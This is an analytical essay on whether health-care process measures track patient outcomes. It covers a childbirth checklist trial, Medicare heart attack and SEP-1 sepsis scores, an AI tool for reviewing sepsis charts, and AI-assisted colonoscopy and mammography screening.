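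A "complier" estimate corrects for this dilution. It is the effect the checklist would need to have had at births where staff used it because of the trial, if those births accounted for the whole difference between the groups. For example, the checklist led to an overall increase of 24 percentage points in the share of practices carried out. If staff used it at 60% of births and it made no difference at the rest, the effect where they used it must have been 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40 points, which is the complier estimate that Kaplan and colleagues report. For stillbirths, the same approach changes the estimated reduction from 9.8 to 14.5 per 1,000.

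This is better than comparing births with and without the checklist, since staff may skip it in an emergency. But the larger figure is no stronger as evidence, because the calculation scales up the uncertainty along with the effect. The calculation also assumes that the programme worked only through use of the checklist, so 14.5 is too high if coaching improved care at births where staff didn't use it.

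Even the smaller figure is open to doubt. Before the trials, facilities recorded about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births, so a fall of 9.8 would mean that a checklist prevented more than half of them. The estimates for different kinds of death are also inconsistent. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that, in the same months, newborn deaths fell by 1.3 per 1,000 and perinatal deaths by 2.6, and neither change was significant. Perinatal deaths are stillbirths plus newborn deaths, so they should have fallen by about 11. Separate statistical models or gaps in the records could explain the mismatch. The Indian facilities' registers were certainly incomplete before BetterBirth. They showed roughly one newborn death in 8,000 births, while the trial's follow-up found about 30 per 1,000 in the first week, although many of those babies would have died after leaving the facility.

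Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the checklist reduces stillbirths when staff use it. However, they chose these months because observers were present, and staff may have used the checklist as much, or as little, at other times. The observers' presence might have made the difference, because people often work more carefully when watched (the Hawthorne effect). Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, interviewed patients in Tanzania who had seen a clinician before or after a research team arrived. The quality of care patients described rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived. In a hospital study, *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, staff cleaned their hands on 78% of required occasions when the observer was obvious and 55% when the observer was hidden.

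The effect is not always so large. *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* found mostly small differences between observed and unobserved care. The effect can also wear off quickly. According to a World Bank blog post on the Tanzanian research, clinicians went back to their usual standard after 10 to 15 patients. The BetterBirth observers were present for long periods, usually six days a week, so staff had time to get used to them.

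Observers watched births in both groups, so any improvement they caused equally in both would not affect the comparison. They could explain the stillbirth result only if they helped more in checklist facilities, perhaps by prompting staff to use what the coaches had taught them. This is possible, because staff in the uncoached facilities washed their hands properly at fewer than 1% of births even with a nurse watching, so observation did little for people who had not learned the routine. But the effect would have to be very large. For comparison, AcademyHealth describes a study of American hospitals in which 7.03% of patients admitted during a week of unannounced inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. The difference is about two deaths per 1,000 patients, in a group with a far higher death rate.

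Observation is a more serious problem for the adherence scores. The observers saw about 3% of the births in BetterBirth, all in the daytime, while the outcome data also covered nights and unobserved facilities. If staff did less when nobody was watching, the programme changed care by less than the 73% and 42% suggest, and the lack of any effect on deaths is less surprising. One remedy, used in a school trial described in another World Bank post, is to add a group that researchers observe but do not otherwise help. In that trial, being observed changed how teachers behaved but not their pupils' test scores, so judging the programme by teachers' behaviour would have given a biased answer.

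The observed facilities were also unusual. In India they were all in the central region, where perinatal deaths were more common. Observers were in 15 of the 60 coached facilities, including all seven in districts that the government had marked as high priority because of their death rates. The checklist might have worked better there than elsewhere, but Delaney and colleagues found no convincing evidence that coaching had a different effect in the central region. Kaplan and colleagues' other positive result was fewer stillbirths with the checklist in facilities where stillbirths had already been rare, which suggests the opposite.

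Chance is probably a large part of the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tested three kinds of death, each once across all births and once in the observed months, and one of the six results was significant (p = 0.03). If the checklist had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because the tests overlap.

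A smaller benefit remains plausible. Giving oxytocin to speed up labour can endanger the baby if nobody monitors the contractions. At two months, staff in coached facilities gave no oxytocin before the birth in 68% of births, compared with 29% in the others. In BetterBirth as a whole, stillbirths were 6% lower in coached facilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another randomised trial of the checklist is under way in several African countries, with coaching adapted to local conditions.

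## American hospital scores for heart attack and sepsis care

Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65, publishes how often hospitals carry out certain recommended steps and bases part of its payments on such scores. The checklist programme in Uttar Pradesh, by contrast, offered facilities no money for higher scores. Large randomised trials had already tested the steps scored for heart attacks, but no trial has tested the full set of steps that Medicare scores for sepsis.

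### Heart attacks: a real link that explains little

In *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes*, Peterson, Roe and colleagues (2006) studied 64,775 patients treated at 350 American hospitals between 2001 and 2003. Most had had the more common type of heart attack, in which the artery is usually only partly blocked. Guidelines recommended nine drug treatments for them, four in the first 24 hours and five at discharge. A hospital's score was the number of these treatments its patients received divided by the number they were eligible for. For example, a patient who was eligible for eight and received six added six to the first number and eight to the second.

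On average, hospitals gave recommended care at 74% of the opportunities to do so. The median score was 63% in the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals and 82% in the highest. In the lowest quarter, 6.4% of patients died in hospital, compared with 4.2% in the highest. After risk adjustment, each 10-point rise in a hospital's score was associated with 10% lower odds of death (confidence interval 3% to 16%).

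A few months later, *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) reported that the process measures Medicare published together explained only 6% of the variation in risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days across 962 hospitals. The measures included aspirin, beta blockers, advice to stop smoking and the time taken to reopen a blocked artery. This result sounds much worse for process measures than the earlier one.

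Both results can be right, because the first measures how much the risk of death changes when the score changes, and the second measures how much of the variation in death rates between hospitals the scores account for. In Peterson and colleagues' data, the correlation between a hospital's score and its death rate was −0.30. Squaring that gives the share of variation explained, 9%, which is not far from Bradley and colleagues' 6%.

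Rough arithmetic shows why the share is so small. Judging by the gap between the top and bottom quarters, a typical hospital's score was about 8 points above or below the average. With the odds of death 10% lower for every 10 points, that difference would change a 5% death rate by about 0.4 percentage points. But the median hospital contributed only 139 patients, of whom about seven would die, and chance alone would typically move its death rate up or down by 1.8 percentage points. So even if hospitals differed only in their scores and luck, the scores would explain only about 5% of the variation in death rates.

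The correlation between process scores and death rates also depends on which measures are used. In Peterson and colleagues' data, how often a hospital gave beta blockers had almost no correlation with its death rate (−0.05 for early use and −0.01 at discharge). The correlations were stronger for newer drugs, which hospitals had taken up very unevenly. The top quarter of hospitals gave one type of intravenous anti-clotting drug to 50% of eligible patients, and the bottom quarter gave it to 17%.

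The strongest correlation (−0.36) was with prescribing clopidogrel, another anti-clotting drug, at discharge. These prescriptions can't have directly prevented deaths in hospital, because only patients who survive their stay receive them. Hospitals that adopted clopidogrel quickly were probably better in other ways, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that the scores partly reflect a hospital's culture and its readiness to take up new treatments.

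Some of the gap in deaths may also come from transfers. Hospitals that can't do heart surgery send patients elsewhere, often the healthier ones first, and the patients who remain are more likely to die. These hospitals also tended to have lower scores. When Peterson and colleagues looked only at hospitals that did bypass surgery, where transfers were rare, death rates were 4.4% in the lowest-scoring quarter and 3.7% in the highest-scoring. That gap is less than a third of the original gap, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

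Peterson and colleagues argue that it matters little for policy whether the treatments explain the link, because high scores identify better hospitals either way. As with the childbirth practices, that argument is less convincing once hospitals are paid for their scores, because a hospital can prescribe more clopidogrel without adopting whatever else made the leading hospitals safer. Its patients should still benefit somewhat, since trials had shown that each of the nine treatments works. The sepsis measure does not have the same trial support for each of its treatments.

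### What SEP-1 requires

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. There are more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States and more than 350,000 deaths. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring hospitals to report how often they completed a set of steps called SEP-1. Such a set is known as a bundle. The main steps are:

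- Within three hours, staff measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics.
- If blood pressure is low or lactate is very high, they also give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is about two litres for a person of 70 kg.
- Within six hours, they repeat the lactate test if the first result was raised.
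- For septic shock, the most dangerous form, they must also give drugs to raise blood pressure if it stays low, and record a second examination of the patient's circulation.

The clock starts at "time zero", when the record first shows a suspected infection, signs such as fever or a fast heartbeat, and a failing organ, all within six hours of each other. Chart reviewers disagree about time zero in almost two out of three cases, according to Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*.

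SEP-1 is scored all-or-nothing. A patient who gets six of seven required steps counts as a failure, just like one who gets none, and the reviewer may stop reading at the first missed step. The heart attack score, by contrast, gave credit for each treatment.

All-or-nothing scoring penalises hospitals for treating sicker patients. Suppose staff carry out each step 90% of the time for every patient, and misses are independent. Care for a patient who needs the three basic steps will then pass 73% of the time, and care for a patient in shock who needs seven will pass 48% of the time. Patients in shock are also much more likely to die. Compliance would therefore be correlated with survival even if none of the steps helped patients.

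At first, hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 results. In August 2023 CMS announced that SEP-1 would count in its Value-Based Purchasing programme, which withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their scores. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of hospital finance managers, puts the pool at about $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027. Only a fraction of that money depends on SEP-1, because the programme has more than a dozen measures.

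### Twelve studies of compliance

Ford and colleagues looked for every study that compared deaths among patients who did and did not get the full bundle, and found 12. Five reported a statistically significant benefit, at least for some patients, and seven did not. None was a randomised trial, and Ford and colleagues judged that none had a low risk of bias.

The five positive studies don't fit together well. One found a benefit only for patients without shock, while another, which did not adjust for how ill patients were, found it only for patients with shock. A study from a single Indonesian hospital also made no adjustment, and reported that 42% of patients died with the full bundle and 89% without it. A gap that large almost certainly reflects differences between the patients. The other two were a South Korean study of septic shock and a very large study of Medicare patients. The Medicare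 study is the best evidence for the measure.

Counting studies for and against is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit. In one of the seven "negative" studies, the odds of death were 26% lower with the bundle, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. Another of the seven, which is more informative, covered 6,404 patients in four hospitals. Of the patients who received the full bundle, 16.6% died, compared with 19.5% of those who did not. After the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and severity, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

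Confounding can also make the bundle look worse than it is. In a study of 977 patients whose blood pressure had already dropped, those who got the full three-hour bundle died more often (36% against 25%), presumably because staff did more for the patients who looked worst. After adjustment, the bundle was associated with 28% lower odds of death, though this could be due to chance. The direction of the bias depends on which patients a study includes, so an overseer can't discount every favourable figure by a standard amount.

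### How complicated cases distort the comparison

Most of these studies relied on billing codes and data fields that are easy to extract from electronic records. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) had clinicians read the charts of 590 patients at four American teaching hospitals. Among the 335 patients who received the full bundle, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the 255 who did not receive it.

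The charts showed that patients who did not receive the full bundle were more often in septic shock than those who did (42% against 32%). They were also more often confused or otherwise mentally impaired (36% against 28%), and more often needed a procedure such as a breathing tube in the emergency department (22% against 12%). More than half had reported no fever or chills, compared with about a third of the others. The main problem turned out to be something other than a bacterial infection in 33% of them, compared with 21% of the others.

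Sepsis takes longer to recognise in a confused patient with heart failure and no fever. Such a patient is also more likely to die, whether or not a missed deadline does any harm.

The table shows how the estimate changed as Rhee and colleagues adjusted for more of these differences. Figures below 1 favour the full bundle.

| What the model adjusts for | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
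|---|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.18 |
| Also the source of the infection | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Also how ill the patient was on arrival | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| Also how complicated the case was | 1.08 | 0.61 to 1.91 |

(The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.71, not 0.60. The difference probably arises because the models also allow for differences between the four hospitals.)

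A researcher with only background data would have stopped at 0.71 and might reasonably have blamed the small sample for the lack of significance. The last two rows required vital signs, laboratory results and a clinician's reading of the notes, and a hospital regulator rarely has all three.

The final estimate is very uncertain because only 81 patients died. It is compatible with anything from a 39% cut in the odds of death to a near doubling. For patients in septic shock, the odds ratio stayed at about 0.5 after adjustment, though with a wide margin of error. Rhee and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock. They may also have adjusted for too much. If slow treatment causes some patients to deteriorate until they need a breathing tube, adjusting for the tube hides part of the harm.

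The reasons for failure suggest another explanation for the weak link. Among patients whose care failed the measure, the most common reasons were too little fluid (31%) and no repeat lactate test (20%). Only 16.5% failed because antibiotics were late, although prompt antibiotics are the part of the bundle with the best evidence. The true share may be higher, because reviewers could stop at the first failure. If late antibiotics raised a patient's risk of death by a hypothetical 5 percentage points, and nothing else in the bundle mattered, the death rate among all patients who failed would be only 0.8 points higher. A measure of antibiotic timing alone would be much more sensitive to this effect.

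### The case for keeping the measure

CMS led the largest study supporting SEP-1, which Townsend and colleagues published in 2022. It covered about 246,000 Medicare patients at more than 3,000 hospitals, according to Ford and colleagues, who call it the most compelling evidence for the measure. Before adjustment, 21.7% of patients who got the full bundle died within 30 days, compared with 30.3% of the others. When Townsend and colleagues matched patients who got the bundle with similar patients who didn't, the difference shrank from 8.6 percentage points to 5.7, and a stricter match reduced it to 4.1. If the true effect were 4 points, the bundle would save one life for every 25 patients who got it because of the measure.

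Even after matching, however, the patients who didn't receive the full bundle of care were much more likely to be in septic shock. Among patients in shock, Townsend and colleagues found that 38% died with the full six-hour bundle and 35% without it. The study also didn't separate patients who arrived with sepsis from those who developed it in hospital, who can be twice as likely to die.

Townsend and colleagues responded to the common criticism that patients with vague symptoms get slower care and do worse. They argued that no adjustment was needed because the clock starts only once a doctor has recorded a suspicion of infection. This would be a good answer if reviewers could agree on when the clock started. It also addresses only delay before the diagnosis, but care for complicated patients can be delayed afterwards too.

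Ford and colleagues did not count a study of New York State's similar bundle. That study found that deaths rose with each hour it took to complete the steps, but it excluded patients who never got the full bundle. Slow completion can also be a sign of a difficult case.

Another way to evaluate SEP-1 is to check whether deaths fell after it was introduced. This avoids comparing patients who are easier to treat with those who are harder to treat, because the mix of patients changes little from year to year. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) followed 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They identified sepsis from test results and vital signs rather than diagnoses, because hospitals that look harder for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone.

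The share of patients who had a lactate test rose from 55% to 77% over the period, with a jump when SEP-1 began. The share who died or were discharged to a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after. An outcome measure can also mislead if it counts only deaths in hospital. These fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospices rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

This is good evidence that SEP-1 did not greatly improve survival, but it doesn't refute the Medicare study. Antibiotic use was already rising before SEP-1, which made no detectable difference to the trend, so the study could reveal little about whether faster antibiotics save lives. The expected effect on deaths was also too small for the study to detect. If the full bundle lowers a patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points and the mandate raised compliance by 10 points, the death rate would fall by 0.4 points. The confidence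 interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 30% fall to a 29% rise. A similar study of 11 hospitals was more precise, but could rule out only a fall of more than about a quarter.

Sepsis Alliance (2025), an American patients' charity, uses Donabedian's three headings to make a different argument. It supports new measures of hospitals' sepsis programmes, deaths and readmissions, but wants to keep SEP-1 alongside them because the first hours of care shape the outcome. SEP-1 is the only national measure of care in those hours. In 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional bodies had recommended retiring SEP-1 in favour of outcome measures, which would leave doctors freer to adapt treatment to the patient.

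The charity is right that a hospital can't learn from its death rate which step went wrong. That is a reason to have some measure of early care, but a simpler one focused on antibiotics for patients in shock might work better. It also doesn't follow that Medicare should base payments to hospitals on the score.

### A language model that raised compliance

Doctors rarely hear how well their care met the SEP-1 standard, which makes it harder for hospitals to raise their scores. Reviewing one case takes 63 steps, so the University of California, San Diego, like other health systems, reports only 20 cases a month, several months after the patients have left.

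*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a remedy in the university's two emergency departments. A small language model read the chart of every sepsis patient at discharge and judged whether the care met SEP-1. It judged each chart three times and took the majority answer. Members of the research team checked the results and agreed with 92%.

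The researchers randomly assigned 66 senior doctors to two groups. Doctors in one group got an email about each of their cases, with either congratulations or an explanation of what had gone wrong and how to improve the care or the documentation. Some also got a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. The other group got feedback only on cases in the monthly sample, three or four months late.

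| | Usual feedback | AI-assisted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 180 |
| Met SEP-1 | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Failed the fluid step | 16 (13.2%) | 3 (1.7%) |
| Got less than the full volume of fluid | 19 of 57 | 19 of 73 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Died within 30 days | 13 (10.7%) | 25 (13.9%) |

The trial also measured deaths, which were more common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.65 to 2.77). Boussina and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths. Even if compliance reduced mortality by the Medicare study's 4 percentage points, a 13-point rise in compliance would prevent about one death in 200 patients, and a trial would need roughly 60,000 patients in each group to detect that. The trade publication HospiMedica, in *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis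 Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026), reported the gain in compliance but not the deaths.

Nearly all of the gain came from the fluid step, and it seems to reflect a change in documentation more than in care. SEP-1 lets a doctor give less fluid if the notes explain why, for example because of heart failure. In each group, 19 patients got less than the full volume, but 16 patients failed the step with usual feedback and only 3 with AI-assisted feedback. The obvious explanation is that doctors in the AI group had learned to write down a reason. Their patients were slightly less likely to have heart failure or kidney disease, two of the usual reasons for giving less fluid. A somewhat larger share of the patients who qualified for fluid did get the full volume in the AI group (74% against 67%), but this too could be chance.

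Recording a good reason for giving less fluid is legitimate and may help the next doctor. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain the result. But a payer who saw compliance rise from 70% to 83% would naturally assume that patients were getting better treatment. The programme head who phoned doctors in the AI group also helped make the final decisions on compliance, so at least one judge knew which group some cases belonged to.

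Several of the researchers, including Ford, had also worked on the 2025 review that found no good evidence that SEP-1 saves lives. They say they raised the score anyway because it is public and affects what Medicare pays.

Other AI tools are meant to improve the care itself. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes an automated system in a 255-bed community hospital that screens all inpatients for early signs of sepsis, and reports that it helped reduce deaths. That claim has a problem that Rhee and colleagues avoided in their 2021 study, because a system that finds milder cases will lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if it saves nobody.

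AI might help overseers more by improving risk adjustment. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* describes a language model that extracted symptoms from the admission notes of more than 93,000 patients as accurately as doctors did. Billing data omit vague symptoms, among other things. If hospitals could extract them cheaply, Medicare could compare death rates more fairly, though it would have to watch for hospitals that recorded more symptoms to make their patients look sicker.

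### What Medicare decided in 2026

CMS issued its latest hospital payment rules on 31 July 2026 and kept SEP-1. HFMA lists it among the Value-Based Purchasing measures for every fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The same programme scores hospitals on deaths after heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease and bypass surgery. The programme has no measure of deaths from sepsis, and the new rules did not add one.

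CMS did add an outcome measure for sepsis to a different program, Medicare's readmission penalties. According to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), hospitals will get two years of confidential reports on how many sepsis patients return within 30 days, and the results will count towards the penalties from fiscal 2030. Some hospitals and other commenters objected that sepsis is too broad a diagnosis to define uniformly. CMS replied that the definition didn't need to be completely uniform and that the measure had been rigorously tested.

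The readmission measure counts only patients who leave hospital alive, so it gives a hospital no credit for preventing a death. The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group, said in its comments on the draft rules that it was optimistic about CMS's work on a more robust measure of sepsis deaths. Until CMS adopts one, Medicare will pay hospitals for completing the sepsis bundle but not for keeping sepsis patients alive.

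## Cancer screening when AI raises the detection rate

The evidence that completing Medicare's sepsis bundle saves lives is weak. Colonoscopy has a process measure with a much better record. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer over many years. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. (Most definitions also count finding a cancer, and some count only routine screening examinations.)

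### A process measure that tracks later cancers

*Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) covers 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 specialists at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health organisation. It found 712 interval cancers, which it defines as bowel cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. The table divides the doctors into fifths by detection rate. Ten thousand person-years is equivalent to 1,000 people followed for ten years.

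| Doctors' detection rate (median) | Interval cancers per 10,000 person-years | Risk compared with the lowest fifth, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| 21.5% | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| 25.7% | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 31.0% | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 38.9% | 4.8 | 0.52 |

Each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. Patients of doctors in the top fifth were 62% less likely to die of an interval cancer than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth.

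The link shows up so clearly partly because doctors' detection rates varied widely, from 7% to 53%, whereas American hospitals' scores for beta blockers were bunched near the top. The study also compared doctors instead of patients. People who grow adenomas are at higher risk of cancer, so comparing patients with and without adenomas could make it look as if detection raises the risk. Corley and colleagues calculated each doctor's rate from routine screening only, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and reason for the examination.

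Doctors with high detection rates may also do other things well, such as removing growths completely, so raising a doctor's rate doesn't necessarily improve patients' outcomes. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (Kaminski and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing whether it does. The study followed 294 doctors in Poland's national screening programme, who received yearly feedback on their rates. Patients of doctors whose rates improved had a 37% lower risk of interval cancer (confidence interval 12% to 55%) and half the risk of dying from it.

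This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most process measures, though it isn't from a randomised trial. Kaminski and colleagues also counted doctors who stayed in the top fifth as having improved, so part of the difference may come from doctors who were good all along.

### What the software finds

Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The detection rate was higher with the software in 42 of the trials. For the three systems with the best evidence, the relative increase was 15% to 26%.

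A slightly older analysis of 44 trials gives more detail about what doctors found. The figures below come from *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) position statement (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Advanced adenomas are large or look more dangerous under the microscope, and are the most likely to become cancer.

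| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 65 | 87 |
| Advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 12 | 13 |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp that could not become cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of adenomas missed | 35% | 16% |

The software added 22 adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, of which about one was advanced. Among the adenomas that doctors found without it, nearly one in five was advanced. If doctors had become better at finding every kind of adenoma by the same proportion, they would have found about 16 advanced ones instead of 13. (These sums are rough, because the two counts come from overlapping but different sets of trials and the figures are rounded.)

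It is uncertain whether the software increases the detection of advanced growths. The rise from 11.5% to 12.7% was only just statistically significant. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites another pooled analysis of 48 trials that found no significant gain in advanced adenomas for any system. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants. The detection rate increased significantly only among people whose stool test had shown hidden blood. Most of that increase came from adenomas of the smallest size class, usually defined as 5 millimetres or less, but it still meant that more patients had to return sooner for another colonoscopy.

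The detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one. This did little harm when the rate depended only on doctors' skill. A doctor who cleans the bowel lining, looks behind its folds and takes time will probably find more small adenomas and more dangerous ones, so finding small ones is a fair sign of a thorough examination. But software can only mark what is already in the camera's view. Shahnaz Sultan, who co-wrote the American guideline on this software, said in a press release that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" at present (Patient Care Online, 2025). If so, the same 8-point rise could prevent far fewer cancers if it comes from software than if it comes from more careful doctors.

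Researchers often still assume that the earlier link between detection rates and interval cancers holds when AI raises the rate. Shinozaki and colleagues write that a 1% improvement in the detection rate "results in" 3% fewer interval cancers, citing Corley and colleagues, who reported an association among doctors. On that assumption, an 8-point rise would prevent about 22% of interval cancers, but no trial has tested this.

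There may also be less to gain where detection is already good. A more recent Polish study by Pilonis and colleagues, summarised by Healio (2025), found that patients had fewer cancers when their doctors' detection rates rose from below 26%, but found no difference when doctors had started higher. The average rate without software in the trials was 37%. Other evidence suggests that the benefit continues at higher rates. Corley and colleagues found no detection rate above which it stopped. In Dutch data on more than 420,000 colonoscopies, described in GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, patients of doctors outside the top fifth for detection had two to three times as many cancers after four years as patients of doctors in it. Detection rates are hard to compare across these studies because people with a positive stool test have more adenomas to find.

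The software probably has some effect on cancer, because some small adenomas grow and a fall in the share missed from 35% to 16% is large. Dominitz, a researcher interviewed in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, says there is good reason to think better detection will reduce cancer, but nobody knows for certain. The American veterans' health system has already made the software available to its doctors, who perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

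### Three guideline panels and one simulation

In March 2025, three expert panels published advice on the software. All three relied on the same ten-year simulation of patient outcomes, because no trial had counted cancers. For every 10,000 people who had a colonoscopy, the simulation predicted that the software would prevent 11 bowel cancers (71 instead of 82) and 2 deaths (13 instead of 15). About 635 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

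- ESGE's panel weakly recommended the software for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to 6. The majority thought most patients would accept more follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer.
- The panel behind *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in the medical journal *The BMJ*, weakly recommended against routine use. It gave more weight to the extra colonoscopies, the anxiety and the risk of overdiagnosis, which means finding something that would never have harmed the patient.
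- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. In AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, its panel accepted the detection rate as an important surrogate but rated the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain.

*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) attributes the disagreement to how the panels judged the uncertainty, what they valued and who sat on them. ESGE's panel consisted of clinicians. *The BMJ*'s included three patients and seven research methodologists, and AGA's had clinicians and methodologists but no patients. Membership can't be the whole explanation, since Sultan and Dennis Shung co-wrote both the *BMJ* and AGA guidelines.

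The panels' disagreement about values may matter less than their shared assumption that detecting more adenomas with software prevents as much cancer as having a better doctor detect them. The simulation's link between detection and cancer comes from Pilonis and colleagues' study of doctors' detection rates. If each adenoma found by the software contributes only half as much to preventing cancer, the benefit falls to five or six cancers prevented per 10,000 people, while the extra follow-up stays the same. Preventing each cancer would then require about 115 extra follow-up colonoscopies, and some of ESGE's 13 supporters might have voted differently.

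### Doctors' detection after working with AI

The trials compared colonoscopies with and without software, often by the same doctors. That comparison is misleading if using the software changes how doctors work when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. After that, the date of the colonoscopy determined whether the software was on. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

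| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that AI had raised the rate by 3 points, but both rates were lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the gains in many randomised trials might partly reflect worse performance without the software, because doctors who get used to prompts may become less attentive without them.

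The fall in detection rates may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled, and the added patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would happen if unusually high rates were returning to the average.

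Finding fewer tiny adenomas is weak evidence of harm if finding more of them is weak evidence of benefit. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were so uncommon that the study couldn't rule out a fall of almost half.

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. It measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which leaves out many of the tiniest growths. Among experienced doctors the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant. Among less experienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with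 the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

For experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds as large as the one in Poland. However, the studies measured different things, and the Norwegian doctors lost the software altogether instead of having it on some days and not others. An editorial on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Loss of skill therefore looks like a real possibility, but researchers have yet to establish that it happens. An overseer could check for it cheaply by recording how well staff perform before AI is introduced and sampling their unaided work afterwards. The Polish centres would have had no sign of a problem without their figures from before AI was introduced.

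### MASAI: counting the cancers that screening missed

Breast screening raises the same question about extra detection, and a Swedish trial, MASAI, went further towards answering it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

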